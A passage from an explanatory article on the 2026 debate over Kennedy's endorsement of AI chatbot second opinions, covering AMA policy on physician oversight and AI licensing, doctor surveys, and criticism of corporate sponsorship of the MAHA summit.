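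Suppose Ruth's chatbot correctly spots the thyroid problem that her doctor missed. She would be right to trust him less about her tiredness, but she could be seriously harmed if she decided the chatbot knows better than he does about everything and stopped taking the heart medicine he prescribed. Kennedy's phrase "any doctor in the country" encourages this general distrust because it gives patients no idea when the doctor is likely to be right. I think this is the best version of the organisations' argument.

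There is a little evidence for it. In the Chinese hospital trial by Chen and colleagues, patients offered a chatbot before their appointment were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. But they were responding to the offer of a chatbot rather than a politician's speech, and some may have been right to question the advice.

The organisations mostly addressed accuracy indirectly, by stressing that doctors ask questions and know the patient's circumstances, which implies that doctors have information AI lacks. This is partly true. In the Boston clinic study, doctors who could examine the patient and open the record made more practical plans than Google's AMIE. But AMIE also asks questions, and in simulated consultations it did so better than doctors. The passages Littrell quoted cite no research on whether doctors or AI are right more often.

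A more accurate chatbot would make fewer mistakes, but it would still be unclear who is responsible for the rest. If Ruth's doctor makes a serious mistake, she can sue him and the state can take away his licence. A chatbot has no licence, and its maker has told users not to rely on it for diagnosis.

### Why the AMA won't call AI a doctor

The AMA had been developing its position all year. In June its House of Delegates, which sets its policy, met in Chicago and voted to keep AI under physicians' oversight, according to Physicians Practice (2026). John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". The delegates also opposed letting insurers use autonomous AI instead of a physician's review to decide whether to cover treatment, JUCM reported, and AMA policy now calls for physicians with the relevant expertise to review those decisions.

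In August the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework for the doctor's role. Medical Economics' *What physicians need to know about the AMA's new AI framework* (2026) describes it as a list of "five enduring responsibilities". According to Axios, these include human connection, clinical judgement and overseeing the responsible use of technology. The introduction describes the responsibilities as stable but accepts that "individual tasks will evolve as technology advances", which leaves room for machines to take over some of what doctors now do.

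Whyte was less flexible when he spoke to Axios. He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Few people would, but Kennedy was recommending a second opinion, which normally comes after a doctor has seen the patient. A fairer question would be whether someone who is still worried after coming home from the emergency room should ask a chatbot about the discharge notes.

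At its November meeting, the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. In a press release headline, the AMA wrote that AI can augment physicians "but don't call it doctor". The word calls for care because a patient who sees an "AI doctor" advertised may assume that it has passed the same exams as a human doctor and answers to the same medical board.

But states, not the AMA, issue medical licences, and a state can let software do some of a doctor's work without licensing it as a doctor. Utah already allows AI to renew prescriptions and to write new ones for acne. The AMA's policy may therefore do more to protect the title of doctor than the work doctors do.

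### Are doctors protecting patients or themselves?

The objectors are probably trying to protect both patients and doctors' interests. The AMA represents doctors, who could lose income and status if patients came to rely on AI. It has also campaigned for years against letting nurse practitioners and other professionals take on more of doctors' work, again citing safety. In its earlier AI principles, the AMA promised to keep lobbying for limits on doctors' liability when they use AI, according to Medical Economics. Its 2026 liability framework has the same goal.

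Even so, the safety argument has support from people with no medical practice to protect. The NOHARM study found that AI recommendations can be dangerous, and the Oxford experiment showed how easily people fail to benefit from a chatbot's good advice. The AMA's policy on insurers also protects patients, who suffer most when software wrongly denies coverage for treatment.

Doctors who are concerned with safety, rather than with protecting their profession, should accept less oversight of any task on which AI has proved reliable. The American Academy of Family Physicians came close to this view in June. In the AMA debate covered by *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), its speaker, LaTasha Seliby Perkins, said "current shortcomings" made it inadvisable to use AI for help with clinical decisions unless a physician verifies its output. She asked for more study instead of a resolution.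 She also objected to Utah's renewals programme, arguing that refilling drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression is more than paperwork. Good trials could show whether she is right on each point.

Whyte told Axios that medicine is "an art", a claim that no trial could refute. But he also said in the interview that physicians have to be in the loop "as it is today", which suggests that the AMA might change its position, though he did not say what would persuade it.

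Emanuel and his co-authors argued in *JAMA* that a doctor who checks a superior AI can make its results worse. If they are right, a rule that always requires a physician would harm some of the patients it is meant to protect. The AMA's case for oversight would be much stronger if it could cite trials in which doctors improved on the results of a current AI working alone.

### What doctors do with AI, and what worries them

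Most of the profession that the organisations spoke for already uses AI. AMA's *Artificial intelligence vs. augmented intelligence* reports that the share of doctors using it in AMA surveys rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. It reached 81% in the survey released in 2026. In that survey, Littrell reported, 85% wanted a say in how their practice adopts AI, and doctors named clear rules on liability as a top priority for regulators. These answers fit the joint statement well, since most doctors seem to want AI provided that they keep control of it.

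Sermo, an online network for doctors, surveyed more than 1,000 doctors about patients who use AI. Of those surveyed, 48% said their patients at least occasionally consulted tools such as ChatGPT before an appointment, and about 95% had some concern about this. 47% were most concerned about misdiagnosis or delayed care, 24% about a lack of clinical nuance, and 17% about declining trust in physicians' expertise.

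The doctors in this poll worried much more about wrong answers than about trust, which the joint statement emphasised. The organisations might have done better to lead with the risk of misdiagnosis, which matters more to patients too. But people who answer a poll on a doctors' website may not be typical, and a poll of doctors' fears doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead patients.

### "Classic pay-to-play"

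The best-known critic from Kennedy's own side is Robert Malone, a vaccine researcher who has questioned the safety of mRNA vaccines and served on a federal vaccine panel under Kennedy. After the summit, he told Perrone, "It was classic pay-to-play." He complained that the physicians, patients and patient advocates who built the movement were not represented there.

Malone had made most of this argument before Kennedy said anything about second opinions. In *The Capture of MAHA*, an essay dated 28 September, Malone (2026) wrote that the list of speakers left him "genuinely taken aback". It lacked the doctors who had lost positions for speaking out, the families who blame vaccines for injuries, the small farmers and the parents. He wrote that these people "were MAHA", rather than "an interest group within MAHA".

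Malone's main example was a panel on affordability, moderated by a CMS official, with speakers from UnitedHealth Group, Elevance Health and AHIP, the health insurers' trade association. He did not mind hearing from insurers, but he asked where the patient with a denied claim was, or the independent doctor who spends hours fighting denials. He mentioned OpenAI and Anthropic only in a long list of companies on the programme. He objected to the access that companies got, and his objection did not depend on Kennedy's remarks about AI.

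Insurers also angered other supporters, O'Connell (2026) reported in *The MAHA Summit Invites Health Insurers to the Discussion* for the conservative site RedState. National Memo described some grassroots activists and influencers as increasingly split from advocates who side with the administration.

Complaints about who gets a place in the movement go back at least to the first summit. Lutfi, a supporter who had helped organise thousands of scientists and clinicians to support Kennedy's confirmation, said there that Kennedy's inner circle regarded them as "all corrupt", according to Scientific American.

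Some activists object to AI, though not to its medical advice. Moms Across America campaigns against the pollution, water use and electricity costs of data centres. Its founder, Zen Honeycutt, worked on Kennedy's presidential campaign. The group did not respond to Perrone's request for comment.

### What the sponsors paid for

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the sponsors, along with Walmart and more than a dozen companies with business pending before the federal government. Perrone's examples included companies working on an experimental cancer test, psychedelic medicines and wearable monitors. Sponsorship cost as much as $300,000, and many sponsors also got to speak on panels.

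Malone, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the organisers had offered companies speaking slots, a say in panel topics and panellists, and a private dinner involving Kennedy and Mehmet Oz of CMS. *RFK Jr.'s Movement Now Has Corporate Sponsors* (Goddard, 2026) quoted a similar Politico report about a dinner with the summit's speakers, including HHS officials. The $300,000 was the top price, so it does not show what OpenAI or Anthropic paid or which benefits they received.

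The cancer test presents a clearer conflict of interest than anything involving the AI companies. Its maker, GRAIL, sponsored the summit and had its chief executive on a panel while the FDA was reviewing the test.

By contrast, the MAHA Center's agenda lists no federal official on either of the AI panels. All six panellists worked for companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and the moderators were a venture capitalist and the head of a hospital system. This made the audience friendly, and no one on either panel represented patients. But the acting head of the FDA was on the panel immediately after OpenAI's, and the reported dinner would have been a better place to talk to officials than a stage.

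The MAHA Center said it coordinates no part of the summit with government. That is hard to take literally, since HHS and CMS officials moderated three of the panels and someone must have arranged that with them. HHS claimed more narrowly that its officials "were not involved in the planning or sponsorship activities" and did not know about the arrangements Bloomberg described. That could well be true. Malone, who quoted the HHS statement, replied that it would be no better if the organisers were selling access to officials who didn't know about it.

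Tony Lyons, the publisher who runs the MAHA Center and the movement's fundraising committee, MAHA PAC, defended the sponsorships at a reception before the summit. He said the aim was "to build the biggest movement we can possibly build" in order to get things done. This makes some sense for food, because activists who want Walmart to sell less ultra-processed food will have to talk to Walmart at some point. But they could do that without taking its money, and Lyons didn't explain in his quoted remarks why the movement needed it.

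### Does the money matter?

Glenn Cohen, a bioethics expert at Harvard Law School, told Perrone that officials at the summit had a "techno-utopian" view of AI. Because Kennedy has spent much of the past year fighting food companies over artificial colours and undeclared additives, Cohen was surprised that he did not also see "the risk that market incentives may diverge from the public good" in AI. Cohen did not accuse anyone of buying influence.

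A developer's incentives could distort a chatbot's medical advice. In the Chinese hospital trial, the researchers suspected that the developers' fear of legal blame had shaped the chatbot's advice. A company could also profit from a chatbot that keeps worried users talking. Kennedy could reply that doctors have incentives too, and that a surgeon might earn more if Ruth has an unnecessary operation, while OpenAI would not. This is a reasonable argument for getting a second opinion from a source with different incentives, but it doesn't show that the AI company has none.

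OpenAI and Anthropic had enough interest in the summit to sponsor it, but that does not show that they bought Kennedy's praise. He was already comparing AI nurses to doctors in March 2025, and the whole Trump administration has been enthusiastic about AI. According to the Politico report that Goddard quoted, the companies' chief executives had recently asked Washington to regulate them, to prevent their tools from wiping out humanity, so they were not simply asking the government to leave them alone.

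The sponsorship also doesn't determine whether Kennedy was right. OpenAI's o1 model outperformed two senior doctors at triage in Boston, and that result doesn't depend on who paid for the Washington conference. The sponsorship matters more for claims that rest on a company's word, mainly the one about malpractice, for which Kennedy cited only a private conversation with the head of a company sponsoring the event.

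### Replies, and what followed

Kennedy himself does not seem to have answered the physicians or Malone. His spokesperson, Emily Hilliard, answered Emanuel by saying, more mildly, that Kennedy wants patients to use AI to make better decisions with their doctors. The six organisations could probably accept most of that. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have replied publicly to either group of critics.

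Two experts partly supported Kennedy. Robert Wachter agreed with him about the benefits to patients, and Emanuel's earlier *JAMA* paper supported Kennedy's claims about AI's abilities. Neither expert endorsed the idea that AI would free people from experts.

In October and November the AMA focused on rules instead of continuing the argument with Kennedy. Besides its framework on liability and its policy on licensing, it called for the FDA to regulate generative AI according to risk, in a press release headed AMA "outlines path forward". Kennedy's own department had taken a similar approach in the FDA's August discussion paper, which sorted medical AI partly by risk.
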